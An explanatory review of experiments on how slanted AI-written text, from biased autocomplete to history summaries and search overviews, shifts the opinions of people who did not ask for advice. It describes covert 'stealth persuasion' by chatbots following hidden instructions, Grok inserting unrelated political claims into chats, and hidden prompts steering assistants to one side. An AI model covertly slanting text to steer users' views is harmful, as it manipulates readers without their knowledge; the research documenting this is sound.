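# How opinions in AI-written text influence people who did not ask for advice

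## What counts as influence without advice-seeking, and how it is measured

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting likely next words. People now read this text in email software, on search pages, in social media feeds and in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of it leans towards one side of a public dispute. Since the early 2020s, researchers have run experiments to test whether this slant changes the opinions of people who had asked for something else.

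In the Seattle General Strike, 65,000 workers stopped work from 6 to 11 February 1919. A person who asks for a summary of the strike may get one that is factually correct but dwells more on the workers' grievances than on the disruption, or the other way round. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this case, among others, in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. People who read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o had not asked it what to think about strikes, but they afterwards gave slightly more liberal answers, on matters such as whether strikes are appropriate, than people who read summaries from Wikipedia.

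A lean of this kind, whether it comes from selection, emphasis or wording, is *slant*, and a text can have it without containing a single error. The difference in measured opinion between people who read the text and a comparison group is an *attitude shift*. (The term also covers a change in the same people from before to after.)

### What the person wanted

Influence counts as occurring without advice-seeking when the person used the AI for some purpose other than getting an opinion. Somebody who asks a chatbot how to vote wants an opinion and expects one, but such requests are rare. The newsletter Free Systems analyzed usage data for Anthropic's chatbot in *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* and found that politics accounts for about half a percent of US conversations, and that only 3% of those end in advice or a recommendation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in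 *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026. About 0.01% of US conversations with Claude asked for a voting recommendation, while about 5.75%, several hundred times as many, touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

The main experiments study requests that stop short of asking for advice, but some of these requests come closer to it than others. Search queries come close. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed people a mock results page for questions such as what to know about raw milk. Some versions of the page included an AI-written summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms. A person who types that query may well be deciding whether to drink raw milk. A request for a summary of events in 1919 is further from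 advice, because few people have a decision to make about them.

Help with wording is even further from advice-seeking. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had people write a short post on whether social media is good for society while a writing assistant suggested ways to continue their sentences. The writers were supposed to give their own opinions and needed the software only for wording.

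At the far end of the scale, the person wants nothing from an AI. Researchers use the term *AI-mediated communication* when an AI system edits, summarises or explains what one person says to another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) studies this on social networks. For more than two years LinkedIn offered to improve its members' draft posts, and X has a feature that explains other people's posts. A member who used the LinkedIn feature wanted better wording, while a colleague who came across the post wanted to know what the member thinks and may not know that a model helped write it, so the same text can put two people at different points on the scale.

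The experiments only loosely imitate the situations these positions describe. Xu and colleagues told participants to browse a fixed page whose links did not work, and no participant had typed the query. Jakesch and colleagues paid people $1.50 to write a post that most of them would presumably never have written otherwise. Laboratory studies of this design cannot show whether someone with a real purpose would read the summary more closely or overlook the slant because they were focused on something else.

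### Where the slant comes from

Developers train language models on huge collections of text and then adjust their behaviour, and ideological leanings can enter unintentionally at several stages of this process. *Latent bias* is the slant a model shows by default, while *prompted bias* is slant that someone asks for, usually through written instructions the reader never sees. Shu and colleagues tested both. For the default summaries, they told GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher, and for the others they first gave it liberal or conservative opinions from survey data.

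An experiment on latent bias estimates how much a model already influences its users, while an experiment on prompted bias estimates how much influence a company or government could achieve if it tried. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to know how large the effect could be, so they made the slant strong. They placed hidden text before and inside each participant's draft, directing GPT-3 to explain either why social media is good or why it is bad. Their results therefore don't show how far an unmodified assistant shifts its users' opinions.

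Jakesch and colleagues call this influence *latent persuasion* because a writing assistant makes some opinions easier to express than others, much as a pre-ticked box on a form makes one choice easier than the alternatives. The term is easily confused with latent bias, which is a slant that nobody asked for. Their study of latent persuasion used an assistant that had been deliberately prompted to be biased.

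Persuasion also differs in whether its intent is disclosed. In *overt persuasion*, a message or conversation is openly about an issue and the model argues for a side. In *stealth persuasion*, the model follows undisclosed instructions to slip arguments into conversations about other things. Grok, the chatbot on X, did something similar but cruder in May 2025, when it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues compared a subtler version with overt persuasion in one sample. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each person's own view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever talk of jobs or money gave it an opening. A second group used an ordinary chatbot for those weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly opposed their view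 of the policy. That conversation moved opinions about ten times as far as the eight weeks of stealth persuasion did.

Strictly, overt persuasion falls outside the subject even when the person did not ask for it, because the person can see that the AI is trying to persuade them. It is still the obvious comparison, since most experiments on AI persuasion have used it.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

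Decades before language models existed, psychologists had proposed explanations for why a text might influence people who were not looking for an opinion. These explanations are compatible, but each predicts larger effects under different conditions.

People who argue for a position tend to adopt it, an effect called self-persuasion. In a 1954 experiment by Janis and King, described in PsyBlog's *How To Encourage People To Change Their Own Minds*, one participant gave a talk to two others, and then a listener spoke on a different topic, so the researchers could compare speakers with listeners. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, judged the results of such experiments to be mixed overall, though in the most recent at the time, people who argued a case accepted it more readily, and for longer, than people who merely received it. If the same holds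 for AI text, writing with a slanted assistant should shift opinions more than reading the same slanted sentences.

Greenwald listed five possible reasons why arguing for a position can change the advocate's own belief. Advocates may attend to and remember the supporting arguments better, or go looking for more of them. They may trust an argument more because it seems to be their own, or build one that suits their way of thinking. Or they may adjust the belief to match their behaviour because a mismatch is uncomfortable, as the theory of cognitive dissonance holds. These reasons don't all apply equally well to autocomplete. When the model supplies the sentence, the writer has not tailored it to their own way of thinking, and it can seem like their own only if they lose track of where it came from. Jakesch and colleagues prefer a related explanation, self-perception theory, which holds that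 people without a firm attitude infer one from their own behaviour.

In Greenwald's own experiments, students learned that they would write essays for one side of a dispute over college education. They then judged arguments from both sides and gave their opinions before writing anything. Their opinions still moved towards the assigned side, so expecting to argue for a position may cause some of the opinion change that the theory attributes to arguing for it.

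A fair test requires researchers to randomly assign people to write or to read. Comparing heavy and light users of the suggestions is a poor substitute. Jakesch and colleagues found a strong influence on participants who often accepted suggestions, but people who probably agreed with the model beforehand also accepted more of them, so accepting suggestions could just as easily be a result of agreeing with the model as a cause.

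In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant. They had a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then asked people what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median guess was 45% when the wheel stopped at 65 and 25% when it stopped at 10.

Anchoring in this original sense mostly concerns numbers. Xu and colleagues extend it to opinions and pair it with primacy, the tendency to remember best what one met first. Under either effect, a summary at the top of a results page should influence readers more than the same summary halfway down, and their experiment tested this by varying the position. But a difference between top and middle would not show which effect caused it, or even that either did, because people may read the top of a page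 and skip the rest.

AI-written text may change people's opinions by telling them something they did not know. Xu and colleagues draw on Sears and Freedman (1965), who argue that unfamiliar arguments change opinions more readily than familiar ones. If so, the effect should be larger on issues that readers know little about. But a rival account makes the same prediction. In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) argue that people who know little about an issue find it hard to assess the arguments and rely on superficial cues instead, such as who is speaking. This would make them easier to persuade even when the arguments are not new to them.

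Experimental design can help separate the accounts. Xu and colleagues had the model write each summary solely from headlines and snippets already on the page, which the control group also saw. A shift in opinion therefore cannot come from facts found only in the summary, though it can come from facts that readers would otherwise have skimmed past. Jakesch and colleagues propose checking whether a writer's sentences move towards the model's side gradually, as they should if arguments persuaded the writer, or lean that way from the first sentence.

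*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951), a classic experiment, found that people were more likely to adopt the position of an argument when its author was an expert. Four weeks later, arguments from less credible authors had changed just as many minds, according to the version of the data in Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*. If AI text works the same way, it should initially shift opinions more among people who trust AI. Most experiments on AI text measure opinions within minutes, when this difference would be largest.

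Readers must also know that an AI is involved for trust in AI to influence them. Such trust can explain the effect of a summary labeled as AI-written, but not much of the effect of a post that a model polished and a colleague signed, because any trust readers have in that post is in the colleague.

Tests of the last two explanations are weaker because researchers can randomly assign summaries but not trust or familiarity, and people who trust AI differ from sceptics in other ways. Xu and colleagues also asked about familiarity after participants had seen the page, to avoid drawing attention to the topic beforehand, so the page itself may have changed how familiar the topic felt.

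### Comparison groups

If people who use a slanted assistant hold different views from people who do not, the two groups may have differed before anyone used it. Researchers address this with *random assignment*, which means choosing randomly who sees the slanted text. With enough people, the groups are then similar in everything else, including traits that nobody measured. Velez and colleagues used a refinement called *block randomisation*, which first sorts people into small sets of similar members and then assigns them randomly within each set.

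The *control group* shows what opinions would have been without the slant, so the choice of control group determines what a result means. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 507 people wrote without an assistant. Xu and colleagues gave 396 people a results page without a summary. Shu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, so their result measures the difference between the two sources, not how far either is from neutral. Velez and colleagues gave the control group the same chatbot without the hidden instruction. This isolates the effect of the instruction, but the comparison can't detect any latent bias in the chatbot because both groups were exposed to it.

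Stating a view can commit a person to it, so Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinion in advance, but had them recall at the end what they used to think. Even these recollections differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant people had used. It seems that some participants had both changed their opinion and misremembered their earlier one.

### Effect sizes

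Studies use different scales, and half a point on a five-point scale is not the same thing as half a point on a twenty-point one. Researchers therefore divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions in the sample spread around their average. The result is a *standardised effect*, often under the name Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average of the exposed group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

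Shu and colleagues scored answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). People who read summaries with a deliberate liberal slant averaged 0.21 points higher than people who read Wikipedia. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of opinions, about 0.75 points, gives a *d* of 0.28. People who read the default summaries averaged 0.10 points higher than the Wikipedia group, a *d* of 0.14. If opinions follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.14 moves the average reader from the middle of the comparison group to about its 56th percentile, and 0.28 to about the 61st.

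Dividing by the standard deviation can considerably change how the effects of two studies compare. In the study by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved participants by 0.05 points, also on a five-point scale, or 0.034 standard deviations. This is an intent-to-treat effect, an average that includes people whose chatbot never raised the policy. A complier effect estimates the shift among those who met the arguments because of their assignment. The default history summaries had twice the effect of the stealth campaign in points, but four times the effect in standard deviations, because opinions about basic income were roughly twice as spread out as those in the history study. Neither ratio is the true one. Standardising makes studies comparable, but it also makes the same movement look bigger in a sample whose members mostly agree.

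### Demand effects

People in experiments often try to guess what the researcher wants, and some answer accordingly. The resulting shift in their answers is called a *demand effect*, and it can be mistaken for persuasion.

In a preliminary experiment by Greenwald, students judged arguments for their assigned side much more favourably than arguments against it, but the instructions had made the purpose fairly easy to guess. When Greenwald rewrote the instructions to call for objective judgement, the gap between the two assigned groups fell from 7.5 points (on an index from −12 to +12) to 3.4 points (on an index from −10 to +10). Greenwald took the drop as a sign that demand effects had probably inflated the earlier figure.

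Jakesch and colleagues separated the writing task from the main attitude question, and afterwards asked participants what they thought the study was about. Only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on people's opinions. The average attitude shift in that experiment was about 0.2 standard deviations. If those 14% had produced all of it by giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, they would have had to shift by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, which is hard to believe. A vaguer wish to go along with the software's suggestions is harder to rule out, because participants could act on it without guessing what the study was about.

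Overt persuasion is more exposed to the problem. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants rated how much the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The openly persuasive chatbot was rated 1.55 standard deviations higher than one that made small talk about autumn, while the stealth chatbot was rated only 0.13 higher. Participants also answered the same questions about basic income immediately before and after the conversation. Some of the tenfold gap between the two treatments could therefore come from people who saw what the conversation was for and answered accordingly, though the experiment can't show how much.

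## Experiments with biased writing assistants

Google's Smart Compose and the predictive text in Microsoft Outlook suggest how to continue a sentence as someone writes it. By 2023, studies had found that biased suggestions can affect what people write in restaurant and film reviews. That year, Jakesch and colleagues ran the first large test, with 1,506 participants, of whether such suggestions could also change opinions on a public issue.

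### How the researchers steered the suggestions

Participants had to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in reply to a post on a copy of a Reddit discussion page. The researchers picked this question because people have mixed views on it, but not views so entrenched that debate is pointless. Apart from the control group, 508 people had an assistant that favoured social media and 491 had one that opposed it. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, the assistant's suggestion appeared in grey, letter by letter, as if a co-author were typing. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different suggestion, or keep typing.

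The researchers steered GPT-3 with instructions, without retraining it. At first, the software put a hidden instruction in front of each draft, such as "Explain why social media is good for society". This worked until a participant argued firmly for the other side. The model then tended to follow the participant's view, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the last sentence of the draft, asking for one more sentence on the assigned side. They also tried fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen examples), but the fine-tuned models produced the intended opinion less reliably.

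When the model suggested a complete sentence, raters judged that it supported the assigned side 86% of the time and was balanced another 8% of the time. When the model finished a sentence that a participant had begun, the share supporting the assigned side fell to 62%, presumably because the first few words had already limited how the sentence could end.

### What people wrote and what they said afterwards

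A separate group of 500 judges labelled each sentence in the finished posts as saying that social media is good for society, bad, both, or neither. People who wrote unaided were mildly critical, describing social media as bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Compared with them, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29 points, or half a standard deviation.

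That is weak evidence about what the writers believed. They were paid the same however long they took, so pressing tab was an easy way to finish early, and some seem to have done that. The posts of those who took less than 160 seconds shifted by 0.38 points. But the posts of those who took between four and six minutes, ample time for five sentences, still shifted by 0.20 points, or 0.34 standard deviations.

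Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting anything from the model, and only 11.5% came entirely from the model. In the remaining quarter, the participant typically wrote the first words and the model supplied the rest. About one person in four accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of the post.

Convenience explains some of the shift in the writing, but probably not all of it. The comparison by writing time isn't conclusive, because participants chose how long to spend. Those who took longer may have had firmer opinions to begin with, so the care they took may not fully explain their smaller shift.

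The survey gives better evidence, because one answer takes no more effort than another. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society and 33% said that it is not. Among people who had written with the favourable assistant, 45% said that it is good. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical assistant shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction, which put the two groups of users about 0.4 standard deviations apart. Simply having an assistant can't explain shifts in both directions.

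The posts shifted more than twice as far as the survey answers. Part of this gap may come from how each was measured, because an average over five or more sentences can reflect small shifts that a single question with a few possible answers would miss. Still, many participants seem to have posted opinions more one-sided than their own.

The consequences for other people who read such posts are part of what Jakesch and colleagues mean by latent persuasion. In a conventional influence campaign, someone composes a message and sends it to an audience, but latent persuasion may happen without such a person. The model produces some opinions more often than others, perhaps by accident, and its users pass them on under their own names. The experiment tested only the effect on the writer. The judges labelled the posts, but nobody measured whether reading them changed the judges' own opinions.

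### Whether participants noticed the slant

Only 10% of participants whose side the assistant took said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted. Even in the second group, more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only 15% said that the assistant lacked expertise.

These figures are hard to interpret because the question combined "balanced" with "reasonable", and a person who thought a suggestion was one-sided but sensible could fairly have agreed. The figures do show that few people objected to the slant, but they are less informative about how many failed to notice it.

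Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants whether the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. About 34% of those on the assistant's side said it had, compared with about 20% of those on the other side. The researchers conclude that people were often unaware of the influence. That is plausible for the posts, which shifted a good deal, but less clear for opinions. The assistant that favoured social media raised the share of people who called it good by ten percentage points, so many of those who denied that the assistant had changed their minds may have been right.

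### From suggestion to opinion

Jakesch and colleagues considered three ways the suggestions could have changed opinions. The model may have supplied arguments the writer had not thought of. The writer may have deferred to the model, as people do to someone who seems to know more. Or the suggestions may have changed the writing process, which in turn changed the writer's opinions.

The researchers doubt that new arguments explain the whole effect, because the posts leaned towards the model's side from the first sentence rather than drifting that way. But the sentences they measured include text that participants accepted from the model. A participant who accepted a suggestion early would have a slanted first sentence whatever they believed, so the timing is weak evidence of when or why beliefs changed. As for deference, participants credited the assistant with expertise, but nothing in their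 comments suggested that they felt obliged to comply with it.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined the writing process more closely. They had 19 people write about social media with a similarly slanted assistant, then immediately played each session back and asked what the writer had been thinking at each point. Many had started with their own ideas. One was thinking of friends made during the pandemic, and another of a wife who had lost friends in political fights online. When a suggestion appeared, they stopped working out what to say and started judging whether they agreed with it.

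Participants readily agreed with the assistant's suggestions. One who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another read the suggestions in full for the first four sentences, then began pressing tab before finishing them. Participants generally felt in control because they could delete or change anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

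However, three of the 19 people found the assistant constantly intrusive. One of them disliked its positive view of social media and responded by writing arguments against that view. The suggestions still had some influence on which points this person's post discussed, but they did not move the post toward the assistant's position.

Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed logs from 1,291 of the 2023 sessions. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one. Suggestions were on screen for roughly 110 seconds of a session lasting about 250. To estimate how much of this was ordinary pausing, the researchers simulated when suggestions would have appeared for the control group, and got 72 seconds. They attribute at least the remaining 37 seconds to reading and judging suggestions.

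They then sorted the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics, such as addiction, bullying and global connectivity. The odds that a topic came up in a person's post were about four times as high if the person had seen at least one suggestion on it. When the researchers counted only the words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Taken at face value, the second result means that an assistant can influence sentences it did not write.

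However, the model continues whatever draft it receives, so someone already writing about loneliness will tend to get suggestions about loneliness. Part of the association may therefore reflect the writer's influence on the model. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable. People with the critical assistant gave more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and people with the favourable one gave more to connections with friends and with the wider world. The assistants must have caused those differences, but the posts in this comparison include suggested text that people accepted. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal.

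### Five more issues

Social media was an easy topic in one respect, since few people have a settled view of its overall effect on society. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and five colleagues (*Science Advances*, March 2026), extended the test to more divisive matters. The paper reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers had put their plans on record beforehand.

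*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second received suggestions in favour of testing from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, about 24 words at a time. A third had no assistant but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated subjects. On a five-point scale, people who had written with the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written unaided.

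In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each of 1,097 people one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, took the liberal side on some topics and the conservative side on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment.

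This time participants had given their opinions weeks before they wrote anything. People who wrote with an assistant moved from those earlier answers towards its side, while the control group did not. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, people who saw the suggestions ended up closer to the assistant's position on every topic.

The early survey fixes a weakness of the 2023 experiment, which relied on participants' memory of their previous opinion. After a gap of weeks, people are also less likely to feel bound by their earlier answer. Jakesch and colleagues had left open whether the effect would persist where people hold stronger views. The choice of topics partly answers this question, since many Americans have long had an opinion on the death penalty.

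The 2023 results are in standard deviations, so the shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale has to be converted before the two can be compared. The standard deviation was about 1.5 points on the basic income question that Velez and colleagues used. If opinions on standardised testing were similarly spread out, the shift would be about 0.3 standard deviations. If the standard deviation was only one point, it would be nearly 0.5. Both estimates are larger than the effect of roughly 0.2 in the first experiment, but the two studies differ in topic, model and survey question, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference.

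About three quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", much as in 2023, and most denied that it had influenced them.

### Writing compared with reading

People who read the same arguments in a fixed list changed their opinions less than people who saw the assistant's suggestions. If the assistant had worked only by giving people information, the list should have worked equally well. This comparison is the closest thing to a test of self-persuasion.

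This rules out the simplest informational account, but it doesn't show that people persuaded themselves. Both groups wrote an essay, one after seeing the arguments and the other while seeing them, so the experiment did not strictly compare writers with readers.

Several other things changed along with the timing. A list is easy to skim, but people Bhat and colleagues interviewed complained that suggestions at the cursor were nearly impossible to ignore. The suggestions also continued the writer's own sentence, which may have made them seem more relevant, and they were fresher in memory when writers took the survey. Any of these differences could make the assistant more effective even if nobody was persuaded by what they had written themselves.

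A stricter test would pair each writer with an observer who sees the same suggestions and watches the essay being written but types nothing. The observers would play the same role as the listeners in Janis and King's 1954 experiment. If the writers' opinions shifted more than the observers', it would be much harder to attribute the difference to timing or relevance.

In the experiment on testing, about 30% of the participants with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. If writers come to believe sentences because they have put their name to them, these participants' opinions should not have changed.

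Participants chose whether to accept suggestions, and this self-selection probably made those who accepted none in 2026 look less persuaded than they were. In 2023, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer of its suggestions, so those who accepted none in 2026 probably started further from its position than the average participant.

Seeing the arguments repeatedly may therefore be enough to shift opinions. Or the suggestions may have affected the sentences that people typed themselves, as the topic analysis by Bhat and colleagues hints, in which case self-persuasion could still be involved. Typing a sentence would be a purer form of self-persuasion than pressing tab to accept a suggestion, because the writer has to put the point into words.

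Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, but named cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning as candidates. In biased scanning, arguments for one side come to mind more easily after the task. Of the three, it best fits the people who accepted no suggestions, because it doesn't require them to have written anything supporting the model's position.

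Experiments with chatbots have had mixed results on whether active participation makes people easier to influence. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, studied overt persuasion on controversial political issues in the US. Messages that used interaction to get people to think an argument through were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. This result counts against a general rule that participation strengthens persuasion, although exchanging messages with a chatbot differs from writing a statement of one's own view.

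Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, did find that talking with a model influenced people more than reading a text, but it influenced their values instead of their opinions. They asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. 150 of them first discussed one of the dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or advocate any value. The other 50 read a fixed text the researchers had compiled from the same three models. All 200 then rated how much they identified with various values. Those who had talked with a model shifted towards personal interests, as opposed to social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more than those who had read the text.

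This result resembles the one for the fixed list, and no one had told the models to take a side, but it has similar limitations. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading. The fixed text also only restated considerations already in the dilemma, while the live models could raise others. The extra time or new content could explain some of the difference.

### How far the results carry

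All the biased-autocomplete experiments used models prompted to be strongly biased, so they do not show whether half as much bias would have half the effect or none.

Jakesch and colleagues point out that their design could also understate the influence of deployed products, because participants used the assistant only once, while people use real ones for years. A single session can't show whether repeated suggestions add up or users learn to discount them.

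There is little reason to think that people scrutinise an assistant more closely when nobody has steered it. In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political proposals, and ordinary versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT turned those views into paragraphs. Participants were asked to edit the paragraphs until they reflected their opinion, but they made changes only 23% of the time.

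The analysis of slower writers meets the charge that paid participants simply rushed, but not the worry that they had little at stake.

The 2026 experiments had further safeguards against demand effects. The unrelated survey questions and the gap of weeks between the first survey and the writing task helped disguise the purpose. In the second experiment, some participants were warned that the assistant was biased. The warning largely revealed the purpose and gave anyone who wanted to appear independent-minded a reason to resist, but it did not reduce the participants' shift.

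A desire for consistency is harder to rule out. Someone who has just written five sentences against fracking may express the same view in the next survey without any lasting change of opinion. Unrelated questions do not prevent this. Neither study surveyed the same people again later, which would have shown whether the change lasted.

Participants in the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues spent an average of 5.9 minutes on the whole task, and the researchers thought the change in opinion was probably temporary. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reported that the team had repeated the result on a second topic and was studying how long the effect lasts. Three years later, Williams-Ceci and colleagues also measured only short-term effects.

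The closest evidence on how long the influence lasts comes from chatbot studies, and it conflicts. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the shift in values had almost disappeared minutes later, when participants considered a new dilemma without AI. But Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats changed moral judgements for two weeks. In that experiment, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to change people's judgements, and neutral chats had no effect.

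No outside group appears to have published a test of biased autocomplete, successful or otherwise. Four of the 2026 paper's six authors had worked on the 2023 paper, and *Reactive Writers* shares three authors and most of its data with the original experiment. The results agree across several topics and three generations of OpenAI's models, which makes a fluke unlikely, but it is unknown whether the effect depends on something particular to this team's software or instructions.

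## Experiments with AI summaries of history and search results

Two experiments, one on history and one on web search, tested whether reading a slanted AI summary is enough to change a person's opinion. People who look up a strike or a health question usually read the answer without arguing for a position in writing, so self-persuasion is unlikely to explain any change in their opinions.

### Four versions of the same two events

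The history experiment by Shu and colleagues had 1,912 participants, who roughly matched the US population in age, education, income and politics. Each person read about two events, the Seattle General Strike and the campaign of the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups that in 1968 demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. Its protests led universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments.

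After reading each text, participants gave their views on related current issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. A shift in these answers means that reading about an old dispute influenced people's views on a current one.

*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team made the texts. The paper is about what readers remembered, but its main experiment has the same events, versions and number of participants as the other paper's, so the two evidently report different measurements from one experiment. The researchers lightly edited the Wikipedia articles to match the AI summaries in length. The opinions they gave GPT-4o for the liberal and conservative versions were answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion.

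People who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47 on the five-point scale, where higher scores are more liberal. Those who read AI summaries averaged 3.57 for the default version, 3.67 for the liberal one and 3.36 for the conservative one. The standardised effects relative to Wikipedia were 0.14, 0.28 and −0.13, respectively. The results were similar for each event.

Karell says in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that he had thought there was a good chance of finding no effect. He attributes the effect to the choice of events, which the team picked because few Americans know much about them. He suspects that summaries of the September 11 attacks or the January 6 Capitol riot would not have changed anyone's opinions, since people already hold strong views about both. That is plausible, but the experiment included no famous event for comparison.

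### Which text leans

Since the comparison was with Wikipedia, the default result could mean that GPT-4o leaned left, that Wikipedia leaned right, or that both leaned left and GPT-4o leaned further.

Karell and colleagues do not believe that any source is unbiased, and chose Wikipedia because people go there to read about history. Some evidence suggests that Wikipedia itself leans left. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compares it with the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI produces with its chatbot Grok, and cites earlier work in which both mostly framed political subjects in a left-leaning way. If this is also true of the Wikipedia articles on the strike and the protests, the default summaries leaned further left than a text that was already left of centre. But the two earlier comparisons covered only 6 and 395 pairs of articles, so we can infer little from them about these particular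 articles.

The deliberately liberal and conservative summaries provide a rough alternative to Wikipedia as the baseline. The midpoint between their readers' average scores is about 3.52. Readers of the default summaries averaged about 0.05 points above it, and readers of Wikipedia averaged about 0.05 points below it. Measured from this midpoint, the default summaries and Wikipedia lean about equally far in opposite directions. There is no better reason to treat the midpoint as neutral than Wikipedia, because GPT-4o may have followed one instruction more fully than the other, but the comparison shows how much the measured lean depends on the baseline.

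Evidence about GPT-4o's own lean has to come from the texts it writes. In supplementary analyses, Shu and colleagues had it summarise many other events of this kind, including race riots against Black Americans and protests against unions, and found that its default summaries tended to have a liberal framing. The tendency remained when they dropped the instruction to act as a historian and teacher. Nobody measured how those other summaries affected readers.

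Comparing the two slanted versions with each other avoids the baseline problem. Their readers ended up 0.31 points apart, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Jakesch and colleagues found a similar gap between people who wrote with the favourable assistant and people who wrote with the critical one, although participants in the history experiment only read summaries.

### What readers remembered

The AI texts differed from Wikipedia in more than slant. Karell and colleagues gave participants multiple-choice questions about each event, using facts that appeared in every version. People who had read the default AI summaries answered more questions correctly than people who had read Wikipedia. The standardised effect was 0.48, more than three times the effect on opinions.

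An earlier and smaller experiment, with 193 people, found the same figure. It compared the AI text with a blog post about the strike written by labour historians at the University of Washington. The researchers had given ChatGPT the test questions and answers and told it to cover them, which gave the AI text an advantage. The larger experiment is fairer in this respect. Its AI summaries had shorter sentences than the Wikipedia texts and scored as easier to read on two standard readability formulas, though Karell and colleagues acknowledge that the way they prepared the texts may explain some of the difference.

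Readers of the default AI summary may have become more sympathetic to the strikers partly because it was clearer than the Wikipedia article. Even if both texts gave the same reasons for the strike and had the same slant, readers might take in more of those reasons from the AI summary and so sympathize more. Clarity cannot explain everything, because people who read the conservative AI version remembered slightly more than readers of the other AI versions, yet their opinions moved in the opposite direction. But the default version was both clearer than Wikipedia and probably more liberal, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

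Learning from a text also does not show that the text is balanced. Readers of all three AI versions knew more about the events than Wikipedia readers did, whichever way their opinions had moved.

### Liberal, moderate and conservative readers

When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries no longer had a significant effect on opinions in any of the three groups, compared with Wikipedia.

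It is common for an effect to be detectable in a whole sample but in none of its subgroups. About 480 people read each version, which is just enough to distinguish a difference of 0.10 points from chance. If the three political groups were about equal in size, the random error within each would be about 1.7 times (the square root of three) as large as in the whole sample. A real shift of 0.10 points in every group would then usually be too small to detect in any of them. The liberal summaries shifted opinions by 0.18 to 0.21 points in each group, which was large enough to detect.

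Shu and colleagues also ran Bayesian analyses, which compare the evidence for an effect with the evidence for none, and found moderate support for no effect of the default summaries within the groups. The strength of that support depends on the effect size being compared with zero, because data that are evidence against a large effect may be compatible with a small one. Even so, the evidence that an unprompted chatbot shifts opinions comes mostly from one comparison, involving two events, that only narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that deliberately slanted summaries shift opinions is much stronger.

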